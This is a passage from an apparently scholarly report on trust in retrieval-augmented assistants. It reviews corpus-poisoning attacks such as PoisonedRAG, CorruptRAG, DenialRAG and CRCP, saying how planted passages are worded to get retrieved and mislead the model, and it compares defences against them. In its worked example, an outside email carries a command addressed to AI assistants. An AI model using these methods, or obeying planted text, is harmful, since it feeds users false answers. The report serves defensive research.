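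#### Text recognition

Software that turns scanned pages into text can get nearly every letter right and still lose the meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract that sets a deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with the earlier figures of 90 days and $5,000 struck through. The software dropped the strikethrough and produced a clause with both deadlines and both penalties. The language model's output then attributed the conflict to "drafting errors" in the contract.

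Sun and colleagues tested ten recognition systems on 570 difficult documents from industry. Where formatting such as colour or strikethrough carried meaning, recognition accuracy averaged 82.9%, but only about 53% of the answers were correct. On watermarked pages, recognition accuracy was 80.5%, yet 90.2% of the answers were correct, because the model could infer damaged words from context, which it could not do for a missing strikethrough. With one of the strongest recognition systems, the retriever found about 11 percentage points less of the needed evidence in the formatted documents than it did with a perfect transcript, while answer accuracy fell by 41 points. So in many cases the system probably retrieved the right clause but misread it. Another language model graded the answers and may have made some errors, but these could hardly explain a difference of that size.

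#### Cutting

Besides its title and date, a passage can lose any definition or exception stated elsewhere in the document. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) compared ways of dividing text and found that very small units, each holding a single proposition, did poorly when the encoder processed them in isolation, which the paper attributes to lost context. Adding information from the surrounding text to each vector improved searches across a whole corpus for most of the methods. This doesn't change the text of the passage, so the model still reads a clause without its title unless the operator adds the title to the text.

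#### Summarising

Some systems store summaries of long documents or condense passages before the model answers. A summary can omit the condition under which a rule applies or introduce new errors. It also has a new author, either a person or a program, so the original author's competence is no longer a reason to trust the wording. Under conditions 1 and 6, an operator would label each summary as a summary and link it to the source text.

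#### Embedding

A retrieval system uses embeddings to choose passages, then gives the model the original text. Information lost in embedding can therefore change which passages the model receives, but not what they say. Embeddings preserve numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on retrieving text by its numerical details, and they averaged 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between numbers depended more on their written form than on their size. Such a model can rate 180 as more similar to 1,800 than to 179.

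Text encoders are also largely insensitive to negation, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), so "staff may claim minibar costs" and "staff may not claim minibar costs" can get similar vectors. In the paper, further training reduced the problem but somewhat lowered performance on other tests.

#### Documenting the reproduction

For a corpus, requirement B.2 means recording the recognition software, the passage length, the encoder and any known faults. Duranti calls this kind of information paradata. Unlike metadata, which describes the record itself, paradata describes the procedures and tools that produced the record and the people who used them.

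A corpus also needs a log that archives do not, because the retriever makes a new selection for every question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what this log should record for each answer: the prompt, its template, the model's configuration and the retrieved context. The retrieved context includes the passages the retriever returned, their source documents and scores, and the access filter applied. An investigator can use the log to tell whether a wrong hotel limit came from a bad document, a bad copy or a bad selection.

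### The travel-expenses corpus under the nine conditions

With some further invented detail, the four documents in the expenses assistant's corpus compare as follows.

| Condition | Colleague's summary, €210 | Outside email, €260 | 2023 policy, €150 | 2026 policy, €180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Identity | username and date on the wiki, not on the passage | an address anyone could fake | on the title page, not on the passage | on the title page, not on the passage |
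| 2 Owner and history | full edit log, no responsible office | neither | finance department, no log | finance department, no log |
| 3 Controlled writing | any employee can edit | anyone can send | finance staff only | finance staff only |
| 4 Recovery | wiki can restore old versions | deleting the email leaves the passage indexed | monthly backup | monthly backup |
| 5 Authoritative version | no official standing | no official standing | superseded but unmarked | in force but unmarked |
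| 6 Faithful reproduction | misstates the policy it summarises | exact copy of the email | exact clause, no heading | exact clause, no heading |
| 7 Retained context | no link to the policy | no related contract or decision | no link to its replacement | no link to its predecessor |
| 8 Authorship | nobody checked the sum | unknown author with an interest | competent, under approval rules | competent, under approval rules |
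| 9 No authority to instruct | contains no command | contains a command to AI assistants | contains no command | contains no command |

**The colleague's summary** is an authentic document with a wrong number in it. Better labels would show that its author does not work in finance, but not that the €210 includes a €30 meal allowance. Its important failures are under conditions 6 and 8. Barring the colleague from writing about expenses would remove the error, but also the only explanation in words that staff use. If the colleague could draft the page and finance had to approve it against the policy, the corpus would gain a correct text that the retriever finds easily.

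**The outside email** fails most of the conditions. An archive would still be right to preserve it as evidence of an attempted fraud, but a retrieval corpus has no use for it, and the simplest remedy is not to index outside mail. If the email gets in anyway, condition 9 would stop the system from following the instruction about the travel agency. Conditions 3 and 5 deal with the false €260, which condition 9 doesn't cover because it is a claim rather than a command.

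The 2023 policy fails mainly on conditions 5 and 7. Deleting it would prevent today's error but cause another, because an employee who files a late claim for a 2025 hotel stay needs the €150 limit. Adding a start date and an end date to the policy would prevent both errors.

**The 2026 policy** is the best of the four and still ranks last, with a score of 0.80. Labels don't change that score, so the software has to use them before it ranks anything:

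*D*(*t*) = the documents in *D* from the responsible office for which start date ≤ *t* < end date

*R*(*q*, *D*(*t*)) = the *k* passages *d* in *D*(*t*) with the highest *s*(*q*, *d*)

Here *t* is the date of the hotel stay. For a stay today, only the 2026 policy passes the filter, so the search returns it even when *k* is 1. For a stay in 2025, the same rule returns the 2023 policy. The filter also makes labeling errors more serious. If someone enters the wrong start date for the 2026 policy, the search excludes it, whereas without the filter it ranked fourth.

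### Archival principles in research on AI data

Most scholars who apply archival ideas to AI write about training data. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, recommend documenting choices as archives do. Archives describe what they hold and record how they decided to take it, and in rigorous cases archivists, curators, records creators and records managers all review the decision. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, also focus on selection, which they treat as a form of power. They regard the huge text collections from which language models first learn as informal archives whose makers decide whose writing to include. They note that filters for "quality" have tended to exclude text by people from poorer, less educated and rural areas.

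The nine conditions do not cover how an operator selects documents, because they derive from requirements about authenticity. An operator could satisfy all nine with a corpus that omits every document one side of a dispute would cite. A log of which documents the operator refused and why, similar to what Jo and Gebru suggest, would at least let an outsider discover the omission.

Work on cultural heritage is closer to condition 6. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) asks about provenance from the original collection through digitisation, about anything removed or added afterwards, and whether any part of the provenance is unknown. The last question is useful for a corpus too, because an empty author field doesn't show whether anyone looked for the author.

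Such lists are harder to apply than to write. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024) reports that machine-learning researchers struggled to apply standard principles of data curation, partly because the two fields use the same words with different meanings. Duranti gives the example of "data", which to an archivist means the smallest meaningful units of information in a record, and to an AI specialist means organised information of any size, factual or not. An engineer could likewise easily take "authentic" to mean "true".

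Scholars also differ on which field should learn from the other. Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarises Frances Corry's argument that archival theory has already shaped how AI researchers document datasets, and that archives could now borrow those practices to explain the background of their own collections. *Memory Without Origin* (2026) instead warns libraries and archives that if they let companies train models on their holdings without provenance conditions, the knowledge will circulate with no traceable origin. Retrieval has an advantage here because each retrieved passage stays separate from the model and can keep its provenance label.

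A smaller group of researchers studies assistants that search historical archives. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of "instant history"*, Finn and Khosrowi (2026) want providers to describe these tools more carefully, so that the public does not mistake a quick answer for historical research. In *Aligner méthode historique et RAG*, Puren, Bian and colleagues (2025) turn historians' standards into requirements for the system. It should link statements to documents, separate quotation from paraphrase and inference, and decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient. Much of this agrees with the nine conditions, but Puren and colleagues also want several sources in view so that readers can debate them, which conflicts with condition 5. For example, a historian of the company's travel rules would want all four hotel limits, whereas an employee filling in a claim needs only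 one.

### Limits of the archival analogy

#### Preserved and in force

Condition 5 goes beyond A.7, the requirement it is derived from. A.7 covers identifying which of several copies of the same record is official. The 2023 and 2026 policies are two different records, each official for its period, so an archive could meet A.7 without identifying which policy applies today. Records managers track when rules lapse, but the authenticity requirements do not depend on that tracking.

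Marking old versions may not be enough either. In law, a court or an agency can change a provision's effect without changing its wording. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) therefore examines whether a legal retrieval system shows the successive versions of the text together with the chain of decisions that have altered how it operates. A workplace has the same problem on a smaller scale if a finance director suspends the hotel limit by email for a trade fair and nobody edits the policy.

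#### Web pages

InterPARES restricts its principles to records, and few web pages meet its definition of a record. A site's owner can rewrite a page without notice, the author may be anonymous, and the page often isn't part of a wider file. Exceptions include a regulator's published decision.

An operator whose assistant searches the open web cannot assign owners to pages, restrict who writes them or decide which one is authoritative. But the operator can save each page as the assistant fetched it, with the address and time. This record of what the assistant read helps someone investigate a bad answer later, but it is not evidence that the page is accurate.

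#### Historians and attackers

Archivists' presumption of authenticity works because most people who handle records have no reason to falsify them, and because a historian can compare sources for months before drawing a conclusion. Neither condition holds when an assistant answers in seconds from a corpus that someone wants to corrupt.

Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 is a forgery. A historian who picks documents at random draws it once in a thousand picks, on average. But an attacker can word the forgery to match a particular question, and the retriever may then return it almost every time someone asks. The overall quality of the corpus is therefore a poor guide to the risk for users who ask that question.

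The benchmark requirements allow evidence to be added up, but this is also less convincing against an attacker, who looks for the weakest control. Condition 3 has to hold for every source the software reads, because strict rules for the finance folder do not compensate for an open mailbox that feeds the same index.

Verification is stronger than presumption, but too slow to apply to every passage when a user asks a question. An operator could verify documents before indexing, starting with those from outside the organisation and those on subjects where a false answer would do the most harm, and rely on presumption for material that only known staff can change.

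## Experiments that poison a corpus

In the travel-expenses example, an outside sender got a false hotel limit into second place with a single email. Security researchers have measured how often such attacks succeed. They usually take a public collection of documents, choose a question and a wrong answer to it, add one or more documents of their own, and ask the system the question. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

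### What a planted passage has to do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, a paper they first posted in 2024, derived two conditions for a successful attack. In the notation used earlier for retrieval, with *A* for the planted passages, *p* for one of them and *a* for the wrong answer, they are:

*p* ∈ *R*(*q*, *D* ∪ *A*)

*F*(*q*, {*p*}, *P*) = *a*

A poisoned passage must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it scores high enough to reach the top *k*. The generation condition is that the model gives the wrong answer when it reads this passage alone. A passage that doesn't produce the wrong answer on its own is unlikely to do so when genuine passages contradict it. A passage that meets both conditions can still fail, because the model usually reads some genuine passages as well.

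The two conditions can conflict, since the text closest to a question may not answer it. Zou and colleagues compared three kinds of planted text, adding five passages per question to a system that fetched five passages for each question. Each cell below gives the share of fetched passages that were planted, followed by the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
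|---|---|---|---|
| only resembles the question | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| only states the wrong answer | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| does both | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

Text that only resembled the question filled the model's input but almost never changed the answer. Text that only stated the wrong answer often changed it, even though nobody had adjusted the text for the retriever. An honest mistake can also meet both conditions if its author happens to use the words people use when they ask, as the colleague's wiki summary did in the travel example. But an honest mistake will rarely appear in five versions unless staff copy it from page to page.

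### Five planted passages among millions

The three collections in the table are standard sets of questions, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, HotpotQA has 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million from web pages. From each collection, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers. They used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question, then checked that it was wrong.

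The experiments covered eight language models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The attack's success rate was 88–97% on Natural Questions, 93–99% on HotpotQA and 89–96% on MS MARCO. Before the attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70–83% of the same questions correctly.

The size of the corpus gave almost no protection, because a planted passage competes for retrieval only with passages close to the same question. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million passages from the December 2018 Wikipedia snapshot that Lewis and colleagues had used, and it succeeded for 94–100% of the questions.

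Keeping the retriever secret would not have helped much either. In a second version of the attack, the attacker knew the retriever's internal parameters and tuned the text to them. With PaLM 2, the attack's success rate stayed at 97% on Natural Questions and fell from 99% to 94% on HotpotQA, possibly because the tuning slightly damaged the text's meaning.

The attack also changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and the system retrieved a planted passage for only 0.3% of those questions. An operator who checks an assistant with a random sample of questions would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

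Much of the attack's success came from planted passages outnumbering genuine ones, because five planted passages could fill all five places in the model's input. When the system fetched 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. The success rate was also lower, at 52–72%, against an agent that searched in several steps before answering.

Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the question and could add text to the corpus, but could not read the corpus or query the model. They argued that adding text is realistic because an insider could write to a company's store, anyone can publish a web page, and, by an estimate they cited, an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In the experiment, they inserted the passages directly into their own copy of the corpus, so they did not test whether Wikipedia's editors would have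 removed the text before anyone copied it.

### One planted document

An editor is more likely to notice five planted passages on the same question than one. Five also outnumber the genuine evidence by more than an attacker could usually expect. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages were relevant.

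Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one document per question. The document presents the correct answer as outdated and the wrong one as current, which exploits language models' tendency to favor recent information. In tests with four GPT models and the same three collections, CorruptRAG succeeded for 84–98% of the questions. They also tested the version of PoisonedRAG that works without knowledge of the retriever, limiting it to one document per question, and it succeeded for 52–83%. A CorruptRAG attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question, but could learn the answer by asking the system beforehand.

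In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) present AuthChain, an attack that supports the wrong answer with invented evidence and an appeal to authority. They designed it to also work on questions that require combining several facts, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks on six models.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) attacked with a document of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and gives a reason for rejecting it, which earlier attackers had tended to avoid. The denial made the attack stronger, even though naming the correct answer might have reminded the model of what it learned in training. When they removed the denial and left only the assertion of the wrong answer, the success rate fell by 17 percentage points on average across four models and three collections.

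They also reran the other attacks on eight models, with one document each, using only questions the system had already answered correctly. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for five of the models. The last column shows an attack that plants an instruction instead of false evidence.

| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
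| Mistral-7B | 68% | 87% | 77% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 51% | 44% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 60% | 82% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 38% | 76% | 44% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 48% | 60% | 60% | 34% |

No attack was the most effective on every model, so an operator who tests a system against only one attack could badly underestimate the danger. Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o under all five attacks and on all three collections. GPT-5.5 resisted AuthChain and DenialRAG better than GPT-5.2, but CorruptRAG still succeeded against it for 69–91% of questions, depending on the collection. Preferring newer information is usually right, and is one of the reasons for using retrieval, but a document's own claim to be new is poor evidence of its date.

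Success rates vary widely between laboratories. The CorruptRAG paper reports 85–89% against GPT-4o for the version that a language model had rewritten to sound natural. Zhurekbay and colleagues got 36–57% with the same version, model and three collections. They had excluded questions that the system already answered wrongly, which may explain part of the gap. Differences in the questions, wrong answers and wording of the planted text could also contribute. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which also compares attacks using one document each, acknowledges that it did not fully equalise document length or the number of language-model calls each attacker could make. The ranking of the attacks is therefore uncertain. The finding that one document is often enough is much firmer, since it holds in both sets of results.

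### Cutting and reranking

Most of these experiments passed the retriever's top passages straight to the model. Many working systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and keeps the best few. A retriever encodes the question and the passage separately, so a reranker is more likely to detect that a passage reads oddly or fails to answer the question. Splitting a planted document into passages can also separate the text that gets it retrieved from the text that misleads the model.

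Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested PoisonedRAG and two other published attacks, The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, with and without these steps. They then built their own attack, CRCP, optimised so that each piece of the planted document would work by itself and rank highly in a reranker's results. The ranges below cover six language models and the same three collections.

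| Attack | Retriever only | With cutting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

To explain the drop, Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives in its best piece:

retention = max *s*(*q*, *c*) / *s*(*q*, *d*), taken over all pieces *c* of document *d*

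With pieces of 128 characters, the median retention was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP. A piece needed a retention of about 0.70 to get through the reranker reliably.

Several details of the study limit how far its figures apply elsewhere. Its pieces were 128 to 512 characters long, or roughly 20 to 85 words, while Lewis and colleagues used passages of 100 words. A short planted text may fit whole into a longer passage, in which case splitting the document would do it little harm. CRCP's attacker also has more resources, since they tune the document using openly available models of the same general type as the victim's reranker. The paper's explanation of why CRCP works is also inconsistent. The text gives a loss of 19 percentage points from dropping the requirement that each piece be coherent, but the figures in the table imply a loss of 49. The comparison between systems doesn't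 depend on that analysis, but the error is a reason to look for support from another study.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, without varying how the documents were split. They trained the rerankers on 1,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of attacks. They then planted five documents for each targeted question. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, and the reranker kept five. These are the attack's success rates for 500 targeted questions from Natural Questions, with Llama3-8B as the language model.

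| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| New attack, reranker unknown | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| New attack, reranker known | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

Both rerankers cut the success of PoisonedRAG and the two versions of CorruptRAG by more than half. Part of this protection may come from a step Yang and colleagues describe, in which the system attaches the question to every candidate passage before reranking. Planted passages then lose the advantage of resembling the question more closely than genuine ones. Reranking also raised the share of correct answers on the clean corpus, from 33.4% to 37.4% with MiniLM, so it would be worth using even without attackers.

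An attacker can regain much of the success lost to reranking by writing text for the reranker. The new attack makes the planted text read like a direct, well-supported answer, and a stronger version then changes about 1% of the text's characters to raise its score. The stronger version succeeded for 58.6% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions and 31.6% of those from MS MARCO, using one planted document against the MiniLM reranker. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 34.8% and 24.4%, using five documents.

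Reranking did least against the plain false statement, whose success rate fell by only seven to nine points. Nobody had distorted this text to attract the retriever, so the reranker had little to penalise. Reranking would do about as little against a colleague's well-written but mistaken page. It therefore seems to protect against clumsy attacks more than against false content.

Neither study includes AuthChain or DenialRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues passed the retriever's top five results directly to the model, so the rates they report may be higher than those for a system with a reranker.

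### What the attacker needs to know about the question

In all the attacks above, the attacker knows the target question word for word, but a real attacker has to guess how users will phrase it. To test a milder version of this problem, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the targeted questions after the passages were in place. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. An attacker who knows the subject and can roughly guess the wording may not need the exact question.

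Sung and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically. They measured exposure, the share of questions for which at least one document planted for that question reached the top ten results. In SciFact, one of their two corpora, they planted five documents per question, or 0.1% of the corpus's 5,183 scientific documents. Their retriever combined keyword matching with an older vector method.

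On 162 longer questions, exposure was 39.5% when documents contained two randomly chosen words from the question, or about a fifth of its vocabulary excluding very short and very common words. With four words, about two fifths of that vocabulary, exposure was 89.5%. When documents contained the question's full wording, exposure was 100% across all 300 questions.

If the attacker knew the full question, one planted document was enough for 100% exposure on SciFact. Planted documents also displaced genuine evidence, as the share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% on the clean corpus to 64.7% with one planted document and 54.7% with five. For over half of the attacked questions, the model would therefore have received both planted documents and genuine evidence, and its answer would have depended on which it used. Sung and colleagues did not test how a model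 would answer, so their exposure rates do not measure how often an attack succeeds.

A broad campaign can also affect questions its documents were not written for. Sung and colleagues planted five documents for every question in NFCorpus, a second collection, so that planted text made up 31% of it. With the vector method alone, 80.5% of the questions brought up a document planted for them, and 96.6% brought up at least one planted document. PoisonedRAG had little effect on other questions partly because its few hundred passages were spread among millions.

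### From a success rate to a risk

A success rate of 90% does not mean that nine out of ten attempts to poison a real system would work. For one planted document and one user, the chance of harm is roughly a product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(accepted) × P(asked) × P(fetched) × P(believed)

A poisoned document misleads a user only if the corpus accepts it, the user asks the question it was written for, the retriever fetches it, and the model then gives the wrong answer. The attack experiments measure the combined probability of the last two steps, assuming the first two have happened. If a corpus accepted one in twenty such documents, for example, a 90% success rate in the experiments would mean that 4.5% of attempts misled a user who asked the targeted question.

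That calculation can also make the risk look too small. An attacker can easily try many times, and an accepted document can mislead everyone who asks the question until someone removes it. An attacker can also choose a question that many people are sure to ask. In the travel example, the outside sender needed little inside knowledge to guess that employees would ask about hotel limits.

Most of the attack experiments used questions with one short, known answer because success is then easy to score. They provide weaker evidence about requests for advice or an overview. *One Shot Dominance* lists open-ended questions and private collections with strict access controls as untested for AuthChain. The success rates here also do not cover the attacks with other aims that Tran and colleagues describe, including those that produce biased answers about a demographic group or extract private text from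 the corpus.

Public collections may also make models look more resistant than they would be with a company's own documents. A language model has often learned the facts in Wikipedia during training, which gives it some basis for rejecting a passage that contradicts them, but it has no such basis for rejecting a false hotel limit at a particular company. However, a company may control its documents more closely than the experiments assume. None of these studies tested both differences together.

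The scoring also adds some uncertainty, because several of the studies count an attack as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, even alongside the right one. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with GPT-4o and no reranker, Nie and colleagues report a success rate of 88.2% and an accuracy of 32.6%. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers, which gives a user some warning. Zou and colleagues also scored responses by hand, and for the version of the attack that doesn't use knowledge of the retriever, the resulting success rates were within five percentage points of the automatic ones. The scoring method is therefore unlikely to explain PoisonedRAG's high rates in the original experiment.

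### The trust conditions that the attacks need broken

All of these attacks work only if condition 3, controlled writing, fails. If the planted documents never enter the corpus, *D* ∪ *A* is *D*, and the attacker has no influence on retrieval. This follows from how the attacks work, but none of the experiments compared corpora with different rules about who may write, so they do not show how well such rules keep attackers out.

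After a planted document enters the corpus, other conditions could still limit its effect. The table lists the conditions most directly relevant to each way of misleading the model.

| Attack | How it misleads the model | Other conditions it needs broken |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | repeats a false statement in several passages | 8, reliable and accurate authorship |
| CorruptRAG | claims that the correct answer is outdated | 1, identity; 5, one authoritative version |
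| AuthChain | invents evidence and authority | 7, retained context; 8, reliable and accurate authorship |
| DenialRAG | invents a correction of the true answer | 5, one authoritative version; 7, retained context |
| Planted instruction | gives the model a command | 9, no authority to instruct |

CorruptRAG illustrates the difference between what is written in a document and what its keeper can establish. If the responsible office marks which version is in force, and the system follows that mark, a planted document gains nothing from text describing it as the latest. Without such marks, the model may have only the document's own text to indicate whether it is current. AuthChain and DenialRAG exploit a similar gap by referring to sources or corrections. If each passage were linked to the records behind it, a reader could look for these and find them missing.

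The attacks that Nie and Yang and their colleagues built work even if no further condition is broken. Their documents get past cutting and reranking because neither step checks where a text came from.

Condition 3 does not protect against insiders. A finance employee who plants a false hotel limit is authorized to write about expenses, and anyone using that employee's stolen password would appear to be. Condition 8 would help if a second person had to approve the figure before it entered the corpus. Otherwise, the operator could still use the change log under condition 2 to find which account entered the figure and everything else that account had written.

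## Experiments with defences that judge documents by their content

Operators often cannot vet everyone who writes to a corpus, so most published defences against corpus poisoning act between retrieval and the answer. In these content-based defences, software judges the retrieved passages by their text or by how well they agree with each other, not by their origin. Such defences work even on anonymous web pages and require no change to the corpus.

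### Filtering suspicious groups

Passages planted for the same question tend to resemble each other, because each must match the question and support the same wrong answer. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, examined 900 cases from three attacks and three collections. In 896 of them, the planted passages lay closer to each other than to the genuine ones. Their defence, GuardRAG, uses this pattern in three steps:

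1. The retriever fetches ten passages instead of five, and the software drops near-identical copies.
2. The software turns the passages into vectors and groups those that lie close together. It sets the cut-off distance separately for each question, at the largest gap in the passages' distances to their nearest neighbours.
3. It scores every group of three or more passages and discards the group with the highest score.

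score = relevance × log(*n* + 1) / spread

Here *n* is the number of passages in the group, relevance is the similarity between the question and the group's centre, and spread is the average distance from that centre. A large, tight group that closely matches the question scores highest. The rule doesn't test whether the group's claim is false, and it discards a group whenever one is large enough, even if nobody has attacked the corpus.

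*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster if its passages are suspiciously similar to one another. The language model then writes out what it learned about the question in training, compares this with the remaining passages, sets aside those that conflict, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable.

When one PoisonedRAG passage was planted for each HotpotQA question, the attack on Mistral Nemo 12B succeeded for 68% of questions without a defence, 54% with clustering alone and 13% with both stages. Clustering did little because a single planted passage has no similar passages to cluster with. Most of the protection came from what the model had learned in training, since it answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents. On Natural Questions it scored 70% without documents and 69% with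 a clean corpus, so retrieval did not improve its accuracy. A model would not, however, have learned a company's private rules in training.

### Answering separately and voting

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG that stops one passage from influencing how the model reads the others. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into small groups, sometimes of one passage each, and the model answers from each group separately. One version then counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the model's predictions for the next word at each step.

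A planted passage can spoil only its own group's answer, so Xiang and colleagues could prove, for some questions, that the final answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. On the RealtimeQA question set, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly without an attack and had such a proof for 38%. The other correct answers might not survive an attack. RobustRAG cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and planted instructions from over 90% to about 10%, in tests that mostly allowed one malicious passage in ten.

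#### A vote on the hotel limit

A simplified version of this defence counts each passage as one vote for the hotel limit it gives. Of ten passages, eight give €180, one gives €150, and one doesn't mention an amount, so €180 leads by seven votes. If an attacker replaces a passage giving €180 with one giving €150, the lead falls by two, because €180 loses a vote and €150 gains one.

| Passages replaced | Votes for €180 | Votes for €150 | Lead |
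|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The correct answer survives three replacements but not four. In general, it survives *r* replacements if 2*r* is smaller than the original lead.

This protection rests on the honest-majority assumption, that honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues use a stricter version that counts only honest passages with useful information. They add that without such a majority, even a person could not answer accurately from the passages alone. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved passages do not directly contain the answer. At that rate, only three of ten passages would vote for the correct answer, and replacing two of those three with malicious passages would be enough to reverse the result.

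#### Ten passages from three publishers

Suppose the ten passages in the original vote came from three publishers.

| Publisher | Passages | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | six for €180 |
| B | 3 | two for €180, one abstention |
| C | 1 | one for €150 |

The vote could withstand three replaced passages, but anyone who gains control of publisher A can rewrite six at once, which changes the result from 8–1 to 2–7. The ten passages made the evidence for €180 look stronger than it was. If each publisher had a single vote, the result would be two to one, and changing either A's or B's vote would reverse it.

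Counting publishers solves the problem only if they are independent. B may have copied its figure from A, or one person may run both sites. Honest mistakes can be overcounted too, since a wrong number that staff paste into five wiki pages gets five votes. The passages' wording may suggest copying, but it cannot show who controls each site. That requires provenance information, so voting depends on conditions 1 and 7 (identity and retained context), even though it was meant to work without them.

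#### Votes against three and five planted passages

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) takes some account of origin by sampling documents according to their rank or reliability. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) describes *ReliabilityRAG*'s underlying method as finding which passages contradict each other and keeping the largest set without contradictions. This favours large consistent groups, much as a vote does.

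Jiao and colleagues compared these defences on HotpotQA. Each defence received the same ten passages per question, and the attacker had planted three or five PoisonedRAG passages. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
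| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

With five planted passages, the genuine passages were no longer in the majority, and both voting methods did poorly. With GPT-4o, they did worse than no defence. The test suits GuardRAG, which removes passages only in groups of three or more. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern it relies on may be too weak when the retriever fetches only a few planted passages. In the previous section's experiments, one planted passage was often enough for an attack to succeed.

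### Finding outliers in a model's internal state

A neural network represents what it reads as a long list of numbers, its internal state. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of planted passages in these numbers instead of in the text. It uses a separate model, so the defence also works when the answering model cannot be inspected.

The separate model first reads the question alone, which gives a state *h*₀. It then reads the question together with each passage *i*, which gives *hᵢ*. The passage's effect is the difference:

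*δᵢ* = *hᵢ* − *h*₀

The software ignores the numbers that barely change with any passage and limits unusually large shifts. It then subtracts the average shift, which removes what all the passages have in common, mainly their topic. Next it calculates the geometric median of the remaining differences, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme passages cannot move this point far. The software drops passages that lie far from both the median and their nearest neighbours, and gives the answering model at most half of the passages fetched.

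These are the results with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. Each cell gives the rate without a defence, followed by the rate with RAGSentinel.

| Model | Measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | attack success | 40% → 4% | 60% → 9% | 34% → 5% |
| Mistral-7B | accuracy, no attack | 71% → 69% | 73% → 68% | 82% → 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | attack success | 38% → 3% | 51% → 6% | 32% → 5% |
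| Llama-3.1-8B | accuracy, no attack | 78% → 71% | 76% → 61% | 86% → 72% |

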